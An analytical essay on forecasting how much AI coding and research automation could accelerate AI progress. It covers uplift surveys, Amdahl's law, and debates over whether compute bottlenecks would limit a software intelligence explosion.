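The other way to estimate labour uplift is to ask people, and their answers depend on the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. Someone who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week is working much faster, but adds little value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

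METR thinks value is closer to what matters for AI progress, and suspects that even these answers are too high. Its own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed a gain of 10x or more on at least two questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. The sample wasn't representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

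Anthropic's staff give higher figures. In early 2026 their estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x. In March, 130 employees from its research teams estimated how much more they produced with the newer Mythos Preview than they would have with no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median was 4x, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%. By the formula that Kwa and Redwood Research use, a labour uplift of 2 should have made software progress nearly 50% faster, so either Amodei was measuring something else or the staff overestimated their gains.

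The trend in reported uplift may be more trustworthy than its level. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, note that uplift in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Employees probably overestimate their uplift, but unless they came to overestimate it by increasing amounts, actual uplift must have risen quickly too.

Staff surveys can also err in the other direction. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used one to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The survey asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found several faults with this:

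- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.
- The survey told staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a dangerous level of capability, and one table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Five people first gave a different answer, and Anthropic went back to those five to ask what they had meant. It did not question the people who had given the reassuring answer.

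One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but it based this on its own tests and the model's months of public use, not on the survey. It also thought Anthropic had asked about the wrong threshold. An AI that did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction would not have replaced the researchers, but it could still make progress much faster.

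### How near a superhuman coder is

AI is already well past human level on tasks with a clear goal and an automatic score. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns that these speed-ups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs should not be expected to gain as much.

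AI is less reliable on messier work, which a superhuman coder would also have to do. In May 2026, Claude succeeded 76% of the time on the most open-ended problems Anthropic's staff gave it, up from about 26% six months earlier, as judged by another Claude model. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the first part of the year.

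If superhuman coders needed even one human intervention per task, they would overwhelm the engineers supervising them. The company with 200 research engineers in the earlier example would have 6,000 agents working at 30 times human speed. Each agent would finish a job that takes a human six hours in 12 minutes, so together they would finish 30,000 such jobs an hour. If half of those jobs needed help once, each engineer would have to step in 75 times an hour, or more than once a minute. A company can't get much out of having thousands of agents until they can work almost without help.

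By the strict definition, nobody had demonstrated a superhuman coder by the autumn of 2026. The automated coder was also some way off. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast at coding, compared with the 20x expected of an automated coder. His estimate predates Anthropic's report of a 45-fold increase in code and METR's November assessment of the company, so it may already be low.

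Going from a 2x speedup to 20x may also take less progress than it seems. As in the earlier example of the twenty-part project, the few tasks that still need people can take most of the time, so an engineer who is twice as fast today could become many times faster after one or two more improvements in reliability.

Outsiders might not notice a sharp acceleration in AI research until some time after it happens. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic told investors that it might not recognise a sharp acceleration until afterwards either, because the data it uses to track its own pace arrives late. In the same filing, it said it could "imminently" reach what its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, based on its internal estimates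 and what it expects of future models.

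## How much faster research goes when coding takes almost no time

A superhuman coder would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. Research would speed up by less, because researchers also do things other than coding. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe computers with many processors, gives the size of the gain. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest goes at its old speed, the whole job goes this many times as fast:

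1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The denominator is the project's new length as a share of its old length. If a project lasts 100 days and 60 of them are spent coding, a coder that is 30 times as fast cuts those 60 days to two and leaves the other 40 unchanged. The project now takes 42 days, so it goes about 2.4 times as fast. If coding takes 90 of the 100 days, the project shrinks to 13 days and goes about 7.7 times as fast.

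| Coding as a share of the work | Speed-up with a coder 30 times as fast | Speed-up with an infinitely fast coder |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| About 83% | 5 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 7.7 | 10 |
| 100% | 30 | No limit |

Beyond a certain point, a faster coder hardly helps, and further large gains require automating more of the job. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that each step towards full automation therefore adds more to the overall speed-up than the last. With AI that is 30 times as fast, going from 50% to 60% automation raises the speed-up from 1.9 to 2.4, while going from 90% to 100% raises it from 7.7 to 30.

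AI 2027 estimates that a superhuman coder would make software progress five times as fast. Saved hours alone would produce that speed-up only if coding took up about 83% of the total time, including time spent waiting for chips, and it probably takes up much less. If the team testing the data filter had spent five days writing and fixing code, four days waiting for the training runs and one day discussing the results, coding would be half the work, and a superhuman coder would make the project 1.9 times as fast. The fivefold estimate must therefore depend on more than saved hours.

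### Where the fivefold estimate comes from

In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100-fold, because the agents would be faster and more numerous than the human engineers, and each would be as good as the best engineer. Waiting, analysis and discussion would then take up most of the research time.

Their estimate comes from asking how a company would reorganise its research if it had almost unlimited code:

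| Change | Estimated effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Giving most of the chips to the most important project for a while | 1.5x to 3x |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2x to 2x |
| Wasting less compute on bugs, idle chips and hopeless runs | 1.2x to 2x |
| Designing more elaborate experiments that test several things at once | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Blind spots that all copies of the same AI share | 0.8x to 1x |

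Combining these factors gives 5.8x, with a 90% range of 3.4x to 10x. The product would be 1.9x if every factor were at the bottom of its range and 18x if every factor were at the top. The paper's final estimate is 5x, which it calls "just a guess".

The first row is the largest, and it includes the estimate's allowance for waiting on experiments. Companies normally split their chips among several teams, because a team can't make good use of them while it is still writing code. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that a team with a fifth of the chips would go only about 1.5 times as fast if it had all of them. For example, the team might code for seven days and then wait five days for a run. With all the chips, the run would take one day, so the cycle would fall from 12 days to eight. If coding took almost no time, the extra chips would cut the cycle from five days to one.

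Lending all the chips to one team leaves total computing power unchanged, because other teams would have been using the chips while that team was coding. The company gains because its most valuable project goes first, and because the team can learn from each experiment before designing the next. The size of the gain depends on how much better the best project is than the others.

None of the ranges in the table comes from data. The authors did survey researchers, but they used the answers to estimate the 25x multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher:

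- They asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, compared with everyone being as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times.
- They ran informal polls on how research speed depends on computing power. From these they estimated that researchers who did everything 30 times as fast, on the same chips, would make progress only about seven times as fast.
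- They also used an earlier survey, which asked five people who had worked at frontier companies to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. The answers for overall AI progress ranged from 1.5x to 20x and averaged about 5x.

These answers make 5x look high for a superhuman coder. If researchers who think, plan and code 30 times as fast would speed up progress about sevenfold, it is surprising that an AI that only codes would speed it up fivefold, even with many copies that are each as good as the best engineer.

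Multiplying separate guesses also tends to give numbers that are too big. When Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same method for a superhuman AI researcher, they got 417x, which they rejected in favour of the 25x that their surveys supported. The five people in the earlier survey also gave separate estimates for each improvement, which multiplied to about 14x, although their direct answers averaged about 5x. One likely reason is that the gains overlap. A company that has already made an experiment smaller saves less by stopping it early. Shrinking 5.8x in the same proportion as 14x to 5x would leave about 2x.

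There are also reasons for a higher estimate, since this one leaves out any help the coder would give with selecting experiments. It also leaves out the training environments that superhuman coders could build, which would make models more capable without any scientific discovery. A multiplier between 2 and 5 seems easier to defend than 5 itself.

### Why the authors lowered the earlier speed-ups

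The fivefold estimate applies once AI can do all the coding. A forecast also needs an estimate of how much AI speeds up research before then, because that affects how soon the milestone arrives. In its December 2025 model, AI Futures Project greatly reduced its estimates of these earlier speed-ups. Two of the changes made the median date for a superhuman coder about two years later, and a third added about another year.

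The new model gives much lower speed-ups than the old one before AI reaches the milestone. The old model assumed that an AI halfway to the milestone, measured in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, would also be halfway from the starting speed-up to the final one on a logarithmic scale. With a start of 1.1x and an end of 5x, the halfway point is about 2.3x. About half of the difference between the models came from fixing a bug in the old calculation, and the rest from dropping an assumption that the team now considers too optimistic. Amdahl's law also suggests a slow start, since automating half of a job less than doubles its speed.

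The new model also includes diminishing returns. Researchers who work twice as fast use up the easy improvements twice as fast, so the boost to software progress fades unless AI help keeps increasing. In the old model, AI that doubled research output would double the rate of software progress for as long as it stayed in use.

The third change was to include experiment compute as an input to software progress. The old model counted only labour, so extra coding helped just as much however few chips the company had. In the new model, better coding adds less and less as the company runs short of compute to test its ideas.

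By November 2026, the new model's forecasts of how much AI would speed up research looked too low. Lifland and colleagues estimated from figures published by METR that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. By the rough conversion given earlier, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires a labour uplift of nearly 4. Lifland and colleagues couldn't establish where the model had gone wrong, and outsiders can't check their estimate closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

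### Newman's objection and the replies

AI 2027's takeoff forecast had already answered a simple objection based on Amdahl's law. If AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, then on a simple reading of the law, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that AI can improve the quality of the work as well as its speed. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't help with it, progress could still more than double, because AI might choose much better experiments and researchers would learn more from each one.

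Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that this works only if progress depends on two things that multiply. Building a better model involves many activities, and excellent work on one doesn't always make up for slow work on another.

Newman imagines research divided into 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at another 40, but gives little help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times as fast. Newman compares the multipliers in AI 2027, which go as high as 2,000, to "pricing to perfection", because even a small activity that stayed slow would rule them out.

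Greenblatt replied that a superhuman AI researcher would do even the last ten activities 30 times as fast as a person. That would raise the limit from 100-fold to 3,000-fold.

Greenblatt also offered a thought experiment about pure mathematics, which needs almost no computing power. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them at 1,000 times normal speed, mathematics would surely advance more than 1,000 times as fast. Mathematics also involves many different activities, so the variety of activities in AI research can't be what prevents a similar speedup. If something does prevent it, Greenblatt thinks it will be a shortage of compute.

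Newman answered that speed and numbers don't help where the AI is incompetent, so an enormous team of fast agents that choose bad experiments might be worth very little. Such agents wouldn't count as superhuman AI researchers, so Greenblatt thought the disagreement was really about how long it takes to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, or how much the coder speeds up research in the meantime.

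The objection doesn't hold for AI that does the whole job, but much of it still holds for a superhuman coder. By definition, such a coder can handle difficult coding tasks, but anything outside coding can still slow it down. Greenblatt conceded that Newman's point about varied activities applies to superhuman coders, though he doubted it would change the final result much. Lifland said Newman's objection was more sophisticated than the one AI 2027 had answered. He also preferred to treat data collection separately from the milestones, so slow data collection could delay progress even after AI had met them.

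Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, discuss a model in which AI research and chip development both become automated. In this model, progress can explode even if some tasks are hard to automate, provided the automation of the rest advances fast enough. But they say there is no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks will slow everything else.

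Chan and colleagues also give a reason to take large speed-ups seriously. AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or if they worked a tenth as fast, so adding researchers or making them faster ought to help a lot. But slowing researchers down can change the pace of research more than speeding them up by the same factor. Suppose half of a research cycle is human work and half is waiting for chips. If people work ten times more slowly, the cycle takes 5.5 times as long, but if they work ten times as fast, it goes only 1.8 times as fast, because the wait for chips stays the same.

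### What researchers can do with almost free code

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work, while Gustafson's law, another rule from computing, is based on the observation that people with faster machines usually take on bigger problems. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both to AI-assisted work. It assumes that AI can't speed up the parts of a task that need new human thinking, so adding agents doesn't finish a novel project much sooner. But the same people can use the agents to complete many more routine projects in the same time.

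For AI research, the most direct gain is less wasted compute. Suppose a team runs 20 experiments, one after another, each taking four days. Bugs ruin three of them. Another seven are clearly failing by the end of the first day but run to the end because nobody is watching. The team gets 17 usable results in 80 days, counting the seven failures. If agents catch the bugs beforehand and stop the seven failing runs after a day, the team gets 20 results in 59 days, or about 1.6 times as many per day. That is within AI 2027's range for the gain from reducing waste. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that even medium-sized experiments at leading companies often run overnight with nobody watching.

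Agents can also reduce the chip time each experiment needs. A researcher might accept code that leaves chips idle half the time, because fixing it would take a week and the experiment takes only three days. An agent could fix it in an hour. If the chips were busy 60% of the time instead of 50%, the company could run 20% more experiments on the same hardware.

Faster coding also makes more ideas worth trying. A manager might refuse to spend an engineer's week on an idea with a 2% chance of cutting training costs by 5%, but agree to an hour of agents' work and a very small test. On average, two out of a hundred such ideas should succeed, as long as the tests are reliable. But researchers had ranked these extra ideas below their current projects, so testing ten times as many ideas would produce much less than ten times the progress.

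A company could also shift towards research that needs a lot of code but not much compute. AI 2027 suggests building very complicated scaffolds, which are programs that help a model use tools and organise its work. The December 2025 model leaves out this possible shift, and Lifland gave that as one reason to expect faster progress after full coding automation than the model predicts.

### What a superhuman coder leaves slow

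Running more experiments creates more results to interpret. If a researcher runs three experiments a week and spends two hours interpreting each, interpretation takes six hours. At 20 experiments a week it takes 40 hours, and the researcher has no time left to think of new ones. The human share of the work therefore grows as coding gets faster, whereas Amdahl's law assumes it stays the same.

The company could also have AI review the results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* treats having AI do the work, having it review the results, and letting it set the research direction as separate steps. Each step removes a delay, so a company whose people still check everything gets slower and slower relative to one that lets AI do the checking. A superhuman coder can find errors in code, but judging whether a result means anything takes research taste.

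Coordination takes time as well. According to Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering that *The Novelty Bottleneck* also discusses, adding people to a late project can make it later. One reason is that the number of pairs who may need to talk grows quickly, from 45 among ten people to 190 among 20. Thousands of agents can exchange information much faster than people can, but researchers still have to agree on what they want the agents to do. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the forecasts of Kokotajlo and colleagues, thinks the scenario may underestimate how much a programmer needs to know about the organisation and the people in it. Without that knowledge, an agent might write excellent code that doesn't fit another team's plans.

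The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that although AI can do very well on research engineering benchmarks, real researchers often have unclear goals and can take a long time to find out whether a change to an algorithm improved the model.

Long training runs may be the hardest delay to remove. Chan and colleagues report that these runs can take three months or more. A company that trained its main models one after another, at three months each, could finish only four a year, however quickly its agents wrote the code. It could partly get around this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model with further training. More efficient training methods would also help. If the company needed only a third of the compute to reach the same capability, a three-month run on the same chips would take one month.

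## Whether computing power for experiments limits the speed-up

Faster coding lets a company prepare more experiments, but it doesn't supply the chips needed to run them. Superhuman coders could shrink the experiments and stop bad runs early, but these savings are limited. Ideas also get harder to find, so later improvements may take more experiments than earlier ones did. Beyond some point, writing more code would add almost nothing to research progress.

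Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considers limited computing power for experiments one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates progress by improving AI software, without added hardware. His analysis, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), restates the objection with a formula from economics that much of the later debate has used.

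### How low the ceiling could be

The formula is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of software progress, L is research labour from people and AI together, and K is experiment compute. All three start at 1, so Y = 3 means progress is three times as fast as today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with compute at the start. Davidson uses 0.5, which makes them equally important.

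The last symbol, ρ (rho), sets how well one input can replace the other. It determines the elasticity of substitution, σ, through the formula σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, and a shortage of one makes the other less useful.

A negative ρ also caps the pace of progress, because L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With ρ = −1, for example, L^ρ is 1/L. If K stays at 1 and labour becomes unlimited, only the compute term is left, and Y = 0.5^(1/ρ). This ceiling is 2 when ρ = −1, so an infinite number of perfect researchers would only double the pace. It is 4 when ρ = −0.5 and 32 when ρ = −0.2.

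The formula would divide by zero at exactly ρ = 0, but as ρ approaches 0 it becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula, Y = L^a × K^(1 − a). With a = 0.5 and a fixed number of chips, Y is proportional to the square root of L. Thirty times the labour then makes progress about 5.5 times as fast, and adding more labour can raise the speed without limit.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 30 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
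|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 4.1 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 4.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 5.5 | 32 | No ceiling |

With 30 times the labour, the speed-up doesn't depend much on ρ unless ρ is very low. Even at −0.4, progress would be about three times as fast. So a fairly severe shortage of chips would still allow a several-fold speed-up, and the objection mainly weakens the claim that progress would keep accelerating. A superhuman coder would raise research labour by less than its speed suggests, because it only does the coding.

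The ceilings apply to a company with a fixed stock of chips. In this formula, tripling the company's experiment compute also triples its ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a limit on what software can do alone isn't a permanent limit on AI progress.

### Davidson's reasons for expecting a high ceiling

Epoch AI had used the formula to argue against an explosion. It took its value of σ, about 0.7, from a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research. That value corresponds to ρ = −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Davidson reports that estimates of ρ from across the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100.

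Estimates from factories may be a poor guide to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by only about a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands, and nobody has tested the formula over that range. The studies also measure what happens when a firm adds workers, not what happens when its workers become smarter or think faster.

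Estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. A manufacturer that doubles its staff without adding machines can't do much with the extra workers this year, but in ten years it may have found a different way to make its product. Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think very fast could reorganise this way in days or weeks.

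A more direct reply is that researchers can run more experiments on the same chips as training becomes more efficient. If they halve the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, they can run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* makes a related criticism of the whole approach. The CES formula describes how labour and compute combine at one moment, so it can't show whether the past year's accumulated improvements have made the same chips more productive, and an explosion depends on that. The outcome then depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

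Researchers could also look for ways to improve AI with little compute, such as writing better scaffolds, collecting better data or learning to extrapolate from very small runs. Davidson points out that one such method is enough for progress to continue, so the objection holds only if a lack of compute blocks all of them.

Davidson's range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, comes mainly from judging that low maximum speed-ups are implausible. After thinking through what abundant labour could do and talking to AI researchers about it, Davidson finds a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. But the two sides disagree about how large the maximum is, and Davidson concedes that a sceptic could simply accept a low one.

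Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, and thinks bottlenecks would probably slow an intelligence explosion only in its late stages. He reasons that parameter values of −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown enormously. But in the table above, 1,000 times the labour already gives a speed-up of 10 at −0.2 and 32 at 0.

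One reader objected that the formula needs an assumption about the starting point. The reader's example was a world with today's chips but only one slow researcher, Bob. Bob could put ρ = −0.4 into the formula and conclude that billions of superintelligences would speed up AI progress only about sixfold, yet today's laboratories are already far more than six times as fast as Bob. Davidson replied that Bob couldn't use more chips, so labour and compute wouldn't matter equally in his world. In ours, companies pay a lot for both top researchers and chips, which suggests that neither is yet a hard limit.

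### What the laboratories' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the factory numbers with data on how AI companies had responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute got much cheaper relative to researchers. If compute can replace researchers, companies should have bought far more of it per researcher, but if the two only work in fixed proportions, compute per researcher should hardly have changed.

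The elasticity σ measures how strongly companies shift towards compute when it becomes cheaper relative to researchers. If its relative price falls tenfold, they use ten times as much compute per researcher at σ = 1, about three times as much at σ = 0.5, and a hundred times as much at σ = 2.

The data cover OpenAI from 2016, Google DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, with one observation per company per year and 27 in total. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two versions of their model, the first of which uses research compute. The second uses the number of "frontier experiments", which they define as research compute divided by the compute the company uses to train its main models, adjusted for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs.

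| Data | σ, using compute | σ, using frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Compute prices measured differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A value above 1 means that labour and compute replace each other easily, and 0 means that adding one is no use without adding the other. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0. So the version with a value above 1 suggests that limited compute wouldn't stop an explosion, while the version with −0.10 suggests that extra labour alone would achieve almost nothing.

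The answers differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Suppose computing gets ten times cheaper while the largest training run gets 1,000 times bigger. An experiment at 1% of the size of the largest run then costs 100 times as much as before. Companies that keep buying more computing may therefore be taking advantage of falling prices or, if they need frontier experiments, paying rising prices for something they can't do without.

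Whitfill and Wu give a reason to doubt the version that uses compute alone. If that version were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't change the estimate, but the estimate changes completely. This test is weaker than it looks because they had no separate data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, as they acknowledge, so prices can account only for differences in headcount.

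The assumed ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 was used for things other than final training runs, though the two figures may classify spending differently. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the error wouldn't matter, but an error that changed over time could make both estimates unreliable.

The version that uses compute isn't entirely stable either. Whitfill and Wu describe the results in the bottom row as qualitatively similar to the main ones, but 0.89 is below 1, the range where compute becomes a bottleneck. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. The findings do show that the answer depends heavily on whether progress needs experiments near the size of the largest models.

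### The slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, take a different approach. Nobody has seen a company whose researchers think 50 times faster than people, so they ask what would happen to one whose researchers were much slower. They imagine three companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
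| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All equal to the median at a leading company today | A normal mix for a company that has grown fast | All as good as the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips (an Nvidia AI chip) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. A year feels like 50 years to them, and the chips seem to run at a fiftieth of their speed, so the table lists AutomatedCorp with 50 years and a fiftieth of NormalCorp's chips. SlowCorp's employees are in the opposite position, with a week to work and a vast number of chips.

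Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp did in its week. If slower and weaker researchers slow a company's progress that much, faster and better ones should speed it up by a similar factor. Greenblatt therefore expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times. These estimates are for AI that does a researcher's whole job, so a superhuman coder would achieve less.

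This argument shares a weakness with the similar one from Chan and colleagues, because slowing researchers down may affect progress more than speeding them up. In the CES formula, this depends on ρ. With ρ = 0, cutting labour to a fiftieth makes progress about seven times slower, and multiplying it by fifty makes progress about seven times faster. With ρ = −0.4, the same cut makes progress 14 times slower, but the same increase makes it only 3.5 times faster. Someone who believes in a compute bottleneck can therefore agree that SlowCorp would do terribly and still expect little speed-up at AutomatedCorp.

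Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this possibility with a wheat farm. With a hundredth of its usual water, the farm grows far less wheat, but with 100 times its usual water it hardly grows more, because it still has the same land. A company that has balanced its spending between chips and staff may be in a similar position. They doubt that this matters much, partly because companies can't buy employees who think faster. They also imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do, and who could wrongly argue that they were already at the point where faster thinking stops helping. Without a specific reason to think that the benefits of faster thinking run out at human speed, we shouldn't assume that they do.

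A critic of the comparison questioned the tenfold guess. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher, no working methods suited to that ratio, and too little time to finish an ordinary large training run. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated far more of its experiments and designed its training runs to finish within a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps not ten times slower. Some of SlowCorp's slowness may therefore come from the sudden change, whereas AutomatedCorp would have plenty of time to adapt.

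Huge numbers of researchers also get in each other's way, and 1,000 groups may make the same 20 discoveries 50 times over. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this by cutting SlowCorp's staff only fivefold while giving AutomatedCorp 50 times as many. But Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that dividing up research and combining the results could also become a bottleneck. In the past, staff and funding usually grew slowly enough for organisations to keep up. AI labour could grow much faster than organisations learn to coordinate it, even with plenty of chips.

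### The test from history

Greenblatt and Lifland's main answer to the wheat example is that the balance between labour and compute has already changed enormously. By their estimate, AI research used over ten million times as much compute in 2025 as in 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the current AI boom, while the number of people working on frontier AI grew perhaps 1,000-fold. If the two inputs were strong complements, one of them should have stopped mattering by now.

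On those figures, compute per researcher has grown 10,000-fold. Under the formula, if labour and compute mattered equally in 2012 and ρ were −0.4, doubling the compute in 2025 would have sped up progress by less than 2%, and companies would hardly have spent billions on compute. If the two mattered equally in 2025 instead, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by less than 2%. Neither result seems believable. Davidson found this argument against the simple formula persuasive and moved further towards values of ρ above −0.2.

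The argument is much weaker if progress is limited by the number of experiments that can be run near the size of the largest models. Suppose a useful experiment takes at least 1% of the compute of the largest training run. A company whose research compute equals one such run can do at most 100 of these experiments. If its research compute and its largest run both grow ten-million-fold, it can still do only 100.

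Davidson guesses that this number fell slightly over the decade, while effective research labour, after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits, grew about tenfold. With ρ = −0.4, extra labour is still useful after a tenfold change. If the two inputs began in balance, doubling the researchers afterwards would speed up progress by about 20%. So companies can be right to compete for researchers today even if they later face a severe bottleneck, once AI multiplies labour by 1,000.

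Supporters of an explosion have replies to this version too. In Forethought's analysis, Davidson argues that training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms didn't improve more slowly. That is some evidence that such experiments aren't essential, though a single laboratory could have kept its own number steady by buying a larger share of the chips. Old discoveries have also stayed in use, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers developed in 2017 with training runs that are tiny by current standards.

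If a company could improve models 100 times as fast at a tenth of the current size, it might do better to work at that size for a while and scale up afterwards. This wouldn't work for every kind of idea, because some abilities hardly appear in small models. Thousands of experiments on models as weak as GPT-2 would probably not have shown anyone how to train a model to reason through hard problems.

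### How far small experiments can go

Small experiments can badly underestimate how much some improvements help at full size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a study that compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design. In training runs of 10^15 calculations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same accuracy. In runs 30 times as large, it needed 26 times less.

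Extending the trend to runs of 10^23 calculations gives an advantage of over 20,000 times. The study's largest experiments used about 10^18 calculations, so this extrapolates by a factor of 100,000. Epoch AI calls the evidence for such a bottleneck suggestive but shaky. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up and had a reason to look for them. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

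Better statistical methods reduce the need for large runs but don't remove it. *Small-Scale Experiments (2026)* works out how to divide a fixed compute budget when the aim is to predict a large model's performance from smaller ones. The best plan includes many runs at the smallest sizes but uses most of the compute for a few runs close to the target size. AI agents would still need the chips for those larger runs even if they carried out this plan perfectly.

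Agents would also have to choose their experiments well, which is where extra labour should save the most compute. *MLS-Bench (2026)* tested this on five language-model training tasks. Each agent could divide the compute of two full training runs among experiments of its choice before submitting its final method. The agents struggled to pick informative experiments and to turn the results into evidence that would hold at larger scale. The test dates from May 2026, and newer models may do better. But the definition of a superhuman coder doesn't require this skill, so an AI could reach that milestone and still choose experiments poorly.

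### How to measure the bottleneck

Forecasters have had to fill the gap with assumptions, some at opposite extremes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to software progress, partly to keep the model simple. Under that assumption, even code that took no labour to write would not speed up progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) leaves out experiment compute and looks only at whether AI labour can replace human labour.

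In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. OpenAI could have used that compute for experiments instead. A company with far more code than it could test would have little reason to choose coding, so OpenAI presumably still found extra labour worth having. But the share may have started out tiny, and OpenAI may have misjudged what it needed.

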